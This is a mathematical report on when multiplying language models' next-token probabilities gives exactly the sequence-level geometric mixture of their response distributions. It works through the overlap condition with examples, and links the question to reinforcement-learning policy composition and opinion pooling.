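# When combining language models token by token gives exactly the sequence-level geometric mixture

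## What are the token-level product and the sequence-level geometric mixture?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. After initial training, developers usually adjust the model so that its responses score well on an objective such as helpfulness, harmlessness, or correct code. They often want several of these at once, in proportions that vary between users, and training a new model for every set of proportions is too expensive. One alternative is to train one model per objective and combine the models' probabilities during generation.

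A common way to combine language models is to multiply their probabilities, each raised to an exponent that reflects the importance of that model's objective. In theory, one should multiply the probabilities of complete responses and rescale the products once so that they sum to one, which gives the sequence-level geometric mixture. Because nobody can list all complete responses, working systems mostly multiply the probabilities of next tokens and rescale at every step, which gives the token-level product. The two procedures generally produce different distributions over responses, but they agree exactly in some cases, which are the subject of this report.

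### Policies, rewards and the reference policy

A *policy* is a language model seen as a distribution over complete responses. Write $u$ for a complete response with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the last of them the end marker. Every probability depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\pi(u)=\pi(u_1)\,\pi(u_2\mid u_1)\cdots\pi(u_n\mid u_1,\dots,u_{n-1}).$$

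Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, say that this factorisation makes it easy to compute the log-probability of a response and to sample responses. The text written so far is a *prefix* $s$, and a *continuation* is everything after it up to the end marker. A cap on length keeps the set of responses finite.

Each objective $i$ comes with a reward $r_i(u)$, a number that scores a complete response. In practice developers usually fit the reward to human judgements about which of two responses is better. Chasing reward alone goes wrong quickly. Liu and colleagues give a toy case in which a summary earns 0 if its length falls in a fixed range and −1 otherwise; a model can collect the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at a permitted length. So training also charges for distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the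 common starting model, which already writes sensible text. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_u \pi(u)\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training for objective $i$ then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_u \pi(u)\,r_i(u)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

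The *regularisation strength* $\beta>0$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence from the reference. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference to obtain a higher reward.

From here on, we use only the divergence just written, called *reverse* KL because it averages over the trained policy's own responses. With other divergences, the optimal combination is no longer a weighted product of the policies. We also assume that all the policies share one token vocabulary, because multiplying next-token probabilities makes no sense when the models split text into different tokens.

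### The optimum for one reward, and for a weighted sum

The maximiser of $J_i$ has a closed form. Let $N_i=\sum_u \pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,e^{r_i(u)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi_i(u)=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,e^{r_i(u)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r_i(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}+\beta\log N_i$. Put this into $J_i$ and the reference policy cancels:

$$J_i(\pi)=\beta\log N_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

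The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi=\pi_i$ and negative everywhere else, so $\pi_i$ is the only optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used training method built on this formula, contains essentially the same derivation. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) uses one algebraic identity to show that the optimum is unique and that the maximum value is $\beta\log N_i$. He also traces the formula back through reinforcement learning and control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

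Now give the objectives weights $w_i$, non-negative and summing to one, and ask for the best policy under the combined reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ with the same $\beta$ and the same reference. The closed form applies to this reward as to any other, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\exp\big(\sum_i w_i r_i(u)/\beta\big)$. Since $e^{r_i(u)/\beta}=N_i\,\pi_i(u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)$, this equals

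$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\prod_i\left(\frac{N_i\,\pi_i(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}\right)^{w_i}=\Big(\prod_i N_i^{w_i}\Big)\prod_i \pi_i(u)^{w_i}.$$

The reference policy has dropped out because the weights sum to one, and the $N_i$ are constants. What remains, after rescaling, is the *sequence-level geometric mixture*:

$$P^*(u)=\frac{1}{C}\prod_i \pi_i(u)^{w_i},\qquad C=\sum_{u'}\prod_i \pi_i(u')^{w_i}.$$

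Here $C$ is a single number for the whole prompt. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove a more general version for a family of divergences, and *PoEM* (2026) gives the reverse-KL case in a few lines. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of combination a product of experts, a name Geoffrey Hinton gave it in 1999. It favours agreement, since $P^*$ gives a response probability zero if any policy with positive weight does.

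The derivation assumes that each $\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for its reward, which real training does not achieve. *PoEM* attributes this to finite model capacity and imperfect optimisation, and works instead with the rewards that the trained policies implicitly represent. Any policy $\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as substituting that reward into the closed form shows. So $P^*$ is always optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards, and the remaining question is how well they match the rewards the developers intended. Shi and colleagues show that if the trained policies' log-probabilities are within a small distance of the optimal ones on every response, the loss from combining the policies is at most proportional to that distance. Their bound applies to the product over complete responses, normalised once, and does not cover a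 product taken token by token.

$P^*$ can also be characterised without rewards. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of divergences $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi_i)$, which makes it the closest compromise between the policies, however they were obtained. Expanding the logarithms shows that this sum equals $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)-\log C$, which is smallest at $P=P^*$.

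### The token-level product

Sampling from $P^*$ is the hard part. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of only twenty tokens, and $C$ is a sum over all of them and the longer ones too. The obvious shortcut is to apply the same recipe to the next token alone. At prefix $s$, the *token-level product* gives the next token $t$ the probability

$$q(t\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\prod_i \pi_i(t\mid s)^{w_i},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{t'}\prod_i \pi_i(t'\mid s)^{w_i},$$

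and a complete response gets the product of these over its tokens, $q(u)=q(u_1)\,q(u_2\mid u_1)\cdots$. The *step normaliser* $Z(s)$ is a sum over the vocabulary, which takes no effort at all once the models have produced their probabilities.

Programmers usually write the rule in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. If model $i$ has logit $h_i(t)$ for token $t$, it gives that token probability $e^{h_i(t)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over the vocabulary. Raising this to the power $w_i$ and multiplying over the models gives $e^{\sum_i w_i h_i(t)}$ divided by a factor that does not depend on $t$, and normalising removes that factor. Averaging the logits with weights $w_i$ and converting the average to probabilities therefore gives $q(t\mid s)$ exactly, and so does averaging log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove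 this for one aligned model and its reference, which they blend to change $\beta$ without retraining. Every model has to run at every step, so using two models takes double the time and memory of ordinary generation.

The logit identity equates two ways of writing the same next-token distribution, so it does not connect $q$ to $P^*$. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two. They derive a mixture over complete responses, note that its normaliser is intractable, and introduce the token-level rule as a "per-token approximation". Chan and colleagues call the distribution normalised at every step the *local* ensemble and the one normalised over complete strings the *global* ensemble.

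By the chain rule, the product of the policies' next-token probabilities along a response equals the product of their probabilities for the whole response. So $q$ and $P^*$ have the same numerator and differ only in their normalisation. Comparing the normalisers gives the exact condition for $q$ and $P^*$ to be equal.

### How multi-objective decoding moves from responses to tokens

The best-known use of the token rule for several objectives is multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. Their derivation includes a step from responses to tokens that is easy to miss in later accounts.

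They start from the closed form for the weighted reward and note that computing its normaliser is "nearly impossible", since it requires a loop over all possible responses. So instead of a distribution to sample from, they seek the single response that is most probable under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. Their main theorem shows that, for a certain threshold, the response with the largest unnormalised score solves this problem. Under reverse KL that score is $\prod_i\pi_i(u)^{w_i}$, so this response is the most probable one under $P^*$. The proof is by contradiction. The score grows with both the reference probability and the weighted reward, so a response with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would have had a larger score. The proof sets the threshold to the weighted reward of the highest-scoring response, so the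 user does not choose it.

A constant factor cannot change which response has the largest score, so the normaliser is gone. The search over all responses is still there. At this point Shi and colleagues write that they can use greedy search "without much performance loss", which turns the search over responses into a choice of one token at a time. Their rule picks the token $t$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \pi_i(s,t)^{w_i},$$

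where $\pi_i(s,t)$ is the probability that policy $i$ writes the prefix $s$ and then $t$. All candidates share the factor for the prefix, so this is the token with the largest $q(t\mid s)$. Their fuller procedure is a beam search, which keeps several partial responses alive and ranks them by the same kind of score.

In the theorem, $\pi_i$ is the probability of a complete response, but in the rule it is the probability of an unfinished one. The theorem covers only the first use. For the second, the paper offers the remark about performance and a set of experiments, but no bound on the loss. Greedy search can also miss the most probable response under the distribution it searches, which is a separate problem from the difference between $q$ and $P^*$. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that decoding a response-level distribution token by token may degrade performance. They also state that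 MOD does not yield a sampling policy, so they could not directly measure its divergence from the reference.

MOD still performed well in experiments. With three equally weighted objectives for a dialogue assistant, it improved overall reward by 12.8% relative to averaging the models' parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, its trade-off curve was generally above the curve for models retrained on the weighted reward, but on the dialogue task it did worse than retraining when the two objectives were harmlessness and humour. These results are good reasons to use MOD, but they are little evidence of how close it is to $P^*$, because retraining reaches the optimum only approximately and the curves plot reward without the KL penalty that $P^*$ balances against it.

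Later papers often shorten this history. *Merge and Guide* (2025) says MOD's closed-form solution simplifies to a linear combination of the models' logits at decoding time, and doesn't mention a greedy step. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) starts from a product of policies over whole responses, takes logarithms, and gets a weighted sum of token logits. Taking logarithms is exact for complete responses, but applying the sum to single tokens is an approximation. *MAVIS* (2025) is more explicit. It calls the response-level solution theoretically correct but computationally infeasible, and guides each token with learned estimates of the reward still to come. MOD is still used as a baseline, for instance in *LLMdoctor* (2026), which combines the token probabilities of one model trained for helpfulness and another trained for harmlessness.

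### A worked example

Suppose two policies have weights $w_1=w_2=\tfrac12$, so that every weighted product is the square root of the product of their probabilities. Both policies give the first tokens $a$ and $b$ probability $1/2$ each. After $a$, both write the ending $e$ with probability 1. After $b$, policy 1 writes $x$ with probability 0.9 and $y$ with probability 0.1, and policy 2 does the reverse. The three complete responses are $ae$, $bx$ and $by$.

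In the token-level product, the first tokens $a$ and $b$ each score $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$. The step normaliser is $0.5+0.5=1$, so $q(a)=q(b)=0.5$. After $a$, the only option is $e$, which scores $\sqrt{1\times1}=1$. After $b$, $x$ scores $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$ and $y$ scores $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. The step normaliser is $0.3+0.3=0.6$, so each gets probability $0.3/0.6=0.5$. The complete responses have probabilities $0.5\times1=0.5$ for $ae$ and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for each of $bx$ and $by$.

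The mixture is computed from the probabilities of complete responses. Policy 1 gives $bx$ probability $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and $by$ probability $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, and these two values are swapped under policy 2. The square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$ for $ae$ and $\sqrt{0.45\times0.05}=\sqrt{0.0225}=0.15$ for each of $bx$ and $by$. These square roots sum to $C=0.5+0.15+0.15=0.8$, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the second-to-last column.

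| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Square root of product | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ae$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| $bx$ | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| $by$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The mixture starts with $b$ with probability $0.1875+0.1875=0.375$. The token-level product starts with $b$ half the time.

Rewards that would produce these policies show which figure is optimal. Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference policy give $ae$, $bx$ and $by$ probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Policy 1 is then the exact optimum for a reward of 0 on $ae$, $\log(0.45/0.25)\approx0.59$ on $bx$ and $\log(0.05/0.25)\approx-1.61$ on $by$. Policy 2 is the optimum for the same reward with the values for $bx$ and $by$ swapped. The average of the two rewards is 0 on $ae$ and about −0.51 on both responses that begin with $b$. If the two objectives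 matter equally, the optimal policy should therefore choose $b$ less often than the reference does. The closed form gives $b$ a weight of $0.5\times e^{-0.51}\approx0.3$ against 0.5 for $a$, so the probability of $b$ is $0.3/0.8=0.375$. The token-level product reproduces the reference policy exactly, and its regularised reward is about −0.255, compared with −0.223 for the mixture.

The two policies assign the same probabilities to the first token, so those probabilities give no reason to prefer $a$. The difference between 0.5 and 0.375 comes entirely from what follows $b$.

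## When exactly are the two distributions the same?

Whether $q$ and $P^*$ are equal depends on a number that measures, at every prefix, how much the policies differ in the probabilities they assign to what follows.

### The step normaliser and the continuation overlap

We ignore policies with weight zero and assume that the rest all give positive probability to the same responses. Optimal policies for finite rewards satisfy this assumption because each gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy. A prefix is *reachable* if the policies give it positive probability.

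Write $sv$ for the prefix $s$ followed by the token $v$, and let

$$g(v\mid s)=\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid s)^{w_i}$$

be the score of $v$ before normalisation, so that the step normaliser is $Z(s)=\sum_v g(v\mid s)$. The *continuation overlap* is the corresponding sum over everything that could follow $s$, up to the end of the response:

$$O(s)=\sum_c\prod_i\pi_i(c\mid s)^{w_i}.$$

$Z(s)$ compares the policies' predictions of the next token, and $O(s)$ compares their predictions of the entire rest of the response. A finished response has only the empty continuation, which has probability 1 under every policy, so its overlap is 1. At the start, the continuations are all the complete responses, so the overlap is the constant $C$ that normalises $P^*$.

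Neither quantity can exceed 1. A weighted geometric mean is at most the weighted arithmetic mean, so $\prod_i\pi_i(c\mid s)^{w_i}\le\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(c\mid s)$, and the right-hand side sums to 1 over all continuations. Equality holds only if all the policies agree on the probability of every continuation of $s$. In the worked example, $O(a)=1$ and $O(b)=0.3+0.3=0.6$.

The overlap also measures how close a single distribution over continuations of $s$ can be to all the policies. The smallest weighted sum of divergences between such a distribution and the policies is $-\log O(s)$, by the same identity that characterised $P^*$ without rewards, applied to continuations of $s$. When the overlap is low, every distribution over continuations is therefore far from at least one policy.

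Every continuation of an unfinished prefix consists of a next token $v$ and a continuation of $sv$. Its probability under each policy factors accordingly, which gives a recursion:

$$O(s)=\sum_v g(v\mid s)\,O(sv).$$

One can compute the overlap of every prefix by working backwards from finished responses, where $O=1$, but with a real vocabulary there are far too many prefixes to do this in practice. Setting every $O(sv)$ to 1 in the formula gives the step normaliser. This assumes that the policies will agree about everything after the next token.

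### The condition and its proof

Although $P^*$ is normalised over complete responses, it has next-token probabilities like any other language model. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, show that the chain rule turns any distribution over finite strings into a sequence of next-token distributions. The ingredient is the *prefix probability*, the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. For the mixture it is

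$$P^*(s)=\sum_c P^*(sc)=\frac1C\prod_i\pi_i(s)^{w_i}\sum_c\prod_i\pi_i(c\mid s)^{w_i}=\frac1C\,O(s)\prod_i\pi_i(s)^{w_i}.$$

Dividing the prefix probability of $sv$ by that of $s$ gives

$$P^*(v\mid s)=g(v\mid s)\,\frac{O(sv)}{O(s)}.$$

One could therefore sample from $P^*$ token by token without any error, if one knew the overlaps. The token-level product uses $q(v\mid s)=g(v\mid s)/Z(s)$ instead. The ratio of the two is

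$$\frac{P^*(v\mid s)}{q(v\mid s)}=\frac{O(sv)}{\bar O(s)},\qquad \bar O(s)=\frac{O(s)}{Z(s)}=\sum_{v'}q(v'\mid s)\,O(sv').$$

Here $\bar O(s)$ is the average overlap after the next token, when that token is drawn from $q$. A token is more probable under the mixture than under $q$ if the overlap after it is above this average, and less probable if it is below. In the worked example the average is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.8$, so $a$ has probability $0.5\times1/0.8=0.625$ and $b$ has probability $0.5\times0.6/0.8=0.375$, as before.

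The condition follows directly. *The token-level product is exact if and only if, at every reachable prefix $s$, the overlap $O(sv)$ is the same for all next tokens $v$ that every policy allows.*

First suppose that, at every reachable prefix, the overlaps are all equal. Each overlap then equals their average, so the ratio above is 1, and $q$ and $P^*$ have the same next-token probabilities at every reachable prefix. By the chain rule, they give every complete response the same probability. Conversely, suppose that the two distributions agree on every complete response. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of the complete responses that begin with it, so the distributions also agree on every prefix probability, and hence on every next-token probability at a reachable prefix. The ratio is therefore 1 for every allowed token, so all the overlaps at that prefix equal $\bar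 O(s)$.

The overlaps have to be equal, but they don't have to be large. If $O(sv)=0.01$ after every possible next token $v$, the policies have very different distributions over the rest of the text, but $q(v\mid s)$ is still exactly right at $s$. If the overlap is 1 after half of the tokens and 0.9 after the others, the policies' distributions are more similar, but $q(v\mid s)$ is wrong.

If the policies do not allow the same responses, the token-level product can reach a prefix it cannot continue. Suppose in the worked example policy 1 could write only $x$ after $b$, and policy 2 only $y$. Then $O(b)=0$ and the mixture never starts with $b$. The token-level product still starts with $b$ half the time, and then every next token scores zero.

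### Why the end marker matters

The end marker makes the condition much harder to meet. Nothing follows it, so its overlap is 1. If a response may stop at $s$, exactness requires $O(sv)=1$ for every other allowed token $v$, so the policies must have identical distributions over everything that could follow those tokens.

Neural language models turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so the end marker has positive probability even as the first token unless a developer blocks it. The token-level product of such models is therefore exact only if they agree completely from the second token onwards. If they do not, stopping is more likely under the mixture $P^*$, which gives the end marker probability $q(\text{end}\mid s)/\bar O(s)$, where $\bar O(s)$ is below 1. Where $q$ gives stopping a probability of one in a billion, say in the middle of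 a word, multiplying it by a modest factor makes no practical difference. But the factor is the inverse of an overlap that can become very small over a long response, so the factor can become very large.

If the policies differ, the two distributions can therefore be the same only when the policies cannot end a response while they still differ on how it could continue, for example when all responses have the same length.

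### The same condition in terms of step normalisers

There is a second way to write the condition, which uses only quantities that the sampler computes anyway. Let $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}$ be the prefixes at which $q$ chooses the $n$ tokens of a response $u$, starting from the empty prefix $s_0$. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives

$$q(u)=\frac{\prod_i\pi_i(u)^{w_i}}{Z(s_0)\,Z(s_1)\cdots Z(s_{n-1})},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{q(u)}{P^*(u)}=\frac{C}{Z(s_0)\,Z(s_1)\cdots Z(s_{n-1})}.$$

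If the two distributions are equal, the product of step normalisers is $C$ for every response. Conversely, suppose that the product has the same value $K$ for every response. Then $q(u)=\frac1K\prod_i\pi_i(u)^{w_i}$, and since the probabilities $q(u)$ sum to 1, $K$ must equal $C$. So *the token-level product is exact if and only if the product of the step normalisers is the same for every complete response.*

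Since $-\log Z(s)$ is zero when the policies agree about the next token and grows as they diverge, we can read this condition as requiring every response to accumulate the same total disagreement over its tokens. The overlap condition is the same requirement stated at each prefix. Because $g(v\mid s)=q(v\mid s)\,Z(s)$, the overlap $O(s)$ is the product of the remaining step normalisers, averaged over continuations sampled from $q$.

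The product of the normalisers over all steps has to be the same for every response. Using the same normaliser at every step does not guarantee this when responses differ in length. If $Z=0.9$ at every step, the product of the normalisers is about 0.35 for a ten-token response and 0.12 for a twenty-token response. Relative to the mixture, the token-level product then favours the longer response by a factor of almost three.

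The step normalisers also don't have to match at each position. Take two policies with equal weights and three-letter responses. Both policies start with $a$ with probability 0.8 and with $b$ with probability 0.2. After $a$, policy 1 gives $x$ probability 0.9 and $y$ probability 0.1, policy 2 does the reverse, and both then produce $e$. After $b$, both produce $e$ second, and the third letter is $x$ or $y$, with the same probabilities each policy used after $a$. The policies therefore differ on the second letter after $a$ and on the third letter after $b$, by the same amount.

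| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Step normalisers | Their product | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $axe$ | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1, 0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $aye$ | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1, 0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $bex$ | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $bey$ | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the first letter, the step normalisers differ, with $Z(a)=0.6$ and $Z(b)=1$, but the overlaps are equal, with $O(a)=O(b)=0.6$. The two distributions are identical, but a small change in the probabilities can break this agreement. If the policies' last choice after $be$ were 0.8 against 0.2 instead of 0.9 against 0.1, $O(b)$ would rise to 0.8. The mixture would then start with $a$ with probability $0.48/(0.48+0.16)=0.75$, while the token-level product would still do so with probability 0.8.

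### Soft values

So far the condition has used only probabilities. Rewards explain where the differences in overlap come from. The *soft value* of a prefix for objective $i$ is

$$V_i(s)=\beta\log\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{r_i(sc)/\beta}.$$

The soft value is an average of the rewards the finished response could receive if the reference policy writes the continuation, with the exponential giving high rewards more weight. For a finished response, it is just the reward. It is also the highest value any policy can achieve from $s$ onwards, counting reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference. This follows from the closed form for one reward, where the best achievable value was $\beta\log N_i$, because the soft value is the same expression with continuations of $s$ in place of complete responses.

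Soft values fix the optimal policy's next-token probabilities. Summing the closed form over all responses that begin with $s$ gives $\pi_i(s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V_i(s)/\beta}/N_i$. Dividing the expression for $sv$ by the one for $s$ gives

$$\pi_i(v\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{(V_i(sv)-V_i(s))/\beta}.$$

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, state the corresponding rule for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, when the objective includes a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. The optimal agent reweights the reference policy's actions by the exponential of their values.

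Let $V_w$ be the soft value for the combined reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$. The probability of a whole continuation under policy $i$ is $\pi_i(c\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{(r_i(sc)-V_i(s))/\beta}$. Putting this into the definition of the overlap, and using the fact that the weights sum to one, gives

$$O(s)=\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(sc)/\beta}\;e^{-\sum_i w_i V_i(s)/\beta}=e^{V_w(s)/\beta}\,e^{-\sum_i w_i V_i(s)/\beta},$$

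and therefore

$$\log O(s)=\frac{V_w(s)-\sum_i w_i V_i(s)}{\beta}.$$

This is never positive. Hölder's inequality states that the average of a product of powers is at most the product of the averages, each raised to its power, when the exponents are non-negative and sum to one. Applied to the quantities $e^{r_i(sc)/\beta}$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)$ as the averaging weights, it gives

$$e^{V_w(s)/\beta}=\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\prod_i\big(e^{r_i(sc)/\beta}\big)^{w_i}\le\prod_i\Big(\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{r_i(sc)/\beta}\Big)^{w_i}=e^{\sum_i w_i V_i(s)/\beta}.$$

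So $V_w(s)\le\sum_i w_i V_i(s)$. Equality holds only if any two of the rewards differ by a constant over the possible continuations of $s$, in which case the policies assign the same probabilities to those continuations.

The two ways of combining the policies now differ in a single term. At prefix $s$,

$$P^*(v\mid s)\ \text{is proportional to}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{V_w(sv)/\beta},$$
$$q(v\mid s)\ \text{is proportional to}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{\sum_i w_i V_i(sv)/\beta}.$$

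The token-level product replaces the soft value of the weighted reward with the weighted average of the soft values. This average is too high wherever the policies disagree about the rest of the sequence. The two distributions are the same exactly when, at each step, the average is too high by the same amount for every possible next token, because normalisation then removes the common factor.

In the worked example, with $\beta=1$, the first reward has $e^{r_1}=1.8$ on $bx$ and $0.2$ on $by$. The reference policy writes $x$ and $y$ equally often after $b$, so $V_1(b)=\log 1=0$, and by symmetry $V_2(b)=0$. Every soft value after $a$ is also zero, so $a$ and $b$ are equally good by the average of the separate soft values. But after $b$, policy 1 reaches its value of 0 by writing mostly $x$, while policy 2 does so by writing mostly $y$. A single policy that weights both objectives equally can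 reach at most $V_w(b)=\log 0.6\approx-0.51$.

### The correction term in reinforcement learning

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, proved the same relation for agents that choose actions $a$ in states $s$. Their objective is the reward plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the agent's policy, which rewards it for keeping its choices varied. The action value $Q^i(s,a)$ is the best total that an agent with reward $i$ can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose one has solved each task separately and now wants the optimal action value for the weighted reward. Their Theorem 3.2, for two tasks, and Theorem A.1, for any number, state that it is

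$$Q^*_w(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q^i(s,a)-C_w(s,a),$$

where the correction $C_w$ satisfies

$$C_w(s,a)=-\alpha\gamma\;\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\log\int\prod_i\pi_i(a'\mid s')^{w_i}\,e^{-C_w(s',a')/\alpha}\,da'\Big].$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The next state is certain, because the sampler simply appends the token. Set $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=\beta$, and replace the integral with a sum over the vocabulary:

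$$e^{-C_w(s,v)/\beta}=\sum_{v'}g(v'\mid sv)\,e^{-C_w(sv,v')/\beta}.$$

This is the recursion for the overlap of $sv$. Both sides equal 1 once the response is finished, so $C_w(s,v)=-\beta\log O(sv)$.

The set-up differs in two ways. The discount below 1 keeps sums over infinite futures finite, and so does a cap on response length. Van Niekerk and colleagues note that the entropy bonus is, up to an additive constant, a penalty for diverging from a uniform reference policy. Adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)$ to the reward for each token in every task replaces the uniform reference with any other. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted reward contains this term exactly once, and the theorem applies unchanged.

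Hunt and colleagues call the uncorrected combination "optimistic". Averaging the action values gives a policy proportional to the weighted product of the separate policies, which for text is the token-level product. The average is calculated as if an agent could collect the best return for every task at once, so it overestimates what is achievable. Haarnoja and colleagues proposed this combination in 2018 and bounded its error, and Hunt and colleagues later replaced the bound with an equation. In van Niekerk and colleagues' restatement of the bound, the optimal value lies between the average and the average minus a correction, which is calculated as if the worst action always followed.

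One of their experiments has the same structure as the worked example. A point moves on a plane that contains three coloured squares. The first task gives a reward of 1 at the green square and 0 at the red one, the second task does the reverse, and both give 0.75 at the yellow square. With equal weights, the combined reward is 0.5 at the green and red squares and 0.75 at the yellow one, so the best policy goes to yellow. But both separate policies tend to move left and down from the centre, so their product strongly favours that direction. Further in that direction the two policies diverge, and the uncorrected combination performed poorly. With a learned estimate of the correction, the point went to the yellow square.

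The proof starts with a correction of zero and applies the recursion repeatedly, with each round including disagreement one step further ahead. After one round, the estimate of $O(sv)$ is just $Z(sv)$. Stopping there would make things worse in the three-letter example above, where token-level sampling is already exact. The one-round correction would multiply the score of $a$ by 0.6 and that of $b$ by 1, lowering the probability of $a$ from 0.8 to about 0.71. The second round includes the equal disagreement after $be$ and restores the probability to 0.8.

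### Marginalisation in opinion pooling

Long before language models, statisticians studied this problem as how to combine several experts' probabilities into one distribution. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. A *logarithmic pool* is their normalised weighted geometric mean, so $P^*$ is the logarithmic pool of the policies' distributions over responses.

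The relevant property is *marginalisation*. If an event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, one can pool the experts' probabilities for each way and then add the results, or add each expert's probabilities and then pool the sums. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the two orders agree for linear pooling but in general disagree for logarithmic pooling. Here, a response can start with $b$ in two ways, $bx$ or $by$. Pooling first gives the mixture's probability of 0.375 for starting with $b$, and adding first gives the token-level product's 0.5.

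No other multiplicative formula would help. McConway showed in 1981 that only linear pools have the marginalisation property, as reported in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997). *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (Genest, 1984) gives the general form, a linear combination of the experts' distributions and one further fixed distribution. These theorems concern rules that must work for every set of experts, so a logarithmic pool can still marginalise correctly for particular experts. The overlap condition identifies the sets of policies for which it does so at every prefix.

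Predicting the next token means conditioning on the prefix $s$ and then summing over everything after the next token. Logarithmic pooling handles the first step correctly because, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, discarding some possibilities and rescaling the rest gives the same result before or after pooling. The mixture's distribution over continuations of $s$ is therefore the logarithmic pool of the policies' distributions over those continuations, whatever probabilities they assign to $s$ itself. So the condition for exactness involves only what follows a prefix.

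Linear pooling has the opposite weakness. Summing preserves the linear pool, but conditioning on a prefix $s$ changes each policy's weight from $w_i$ to one proportional to $w_i\,\pi_i(s)$, so averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights does not generally reproduce the average of the response distributions. No useful rule avoids both problems. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool commutes with Bayesian updating, of which conditioning on a prefix is a simple case. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a rule commutes with updating and computes each event's probability only from the experts' probabilities for that event, it must copy a single expert.

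According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Lindley did not regard this as a defect, and neither did Genest and Zidek. They argued that a pooled distribution does not represent anyone's belief and need not behave as if it did. That argument is fair for a panel of experts, but it does not help here, because the weighted objective has one optimum and only one of the two orders of calculation gives it.

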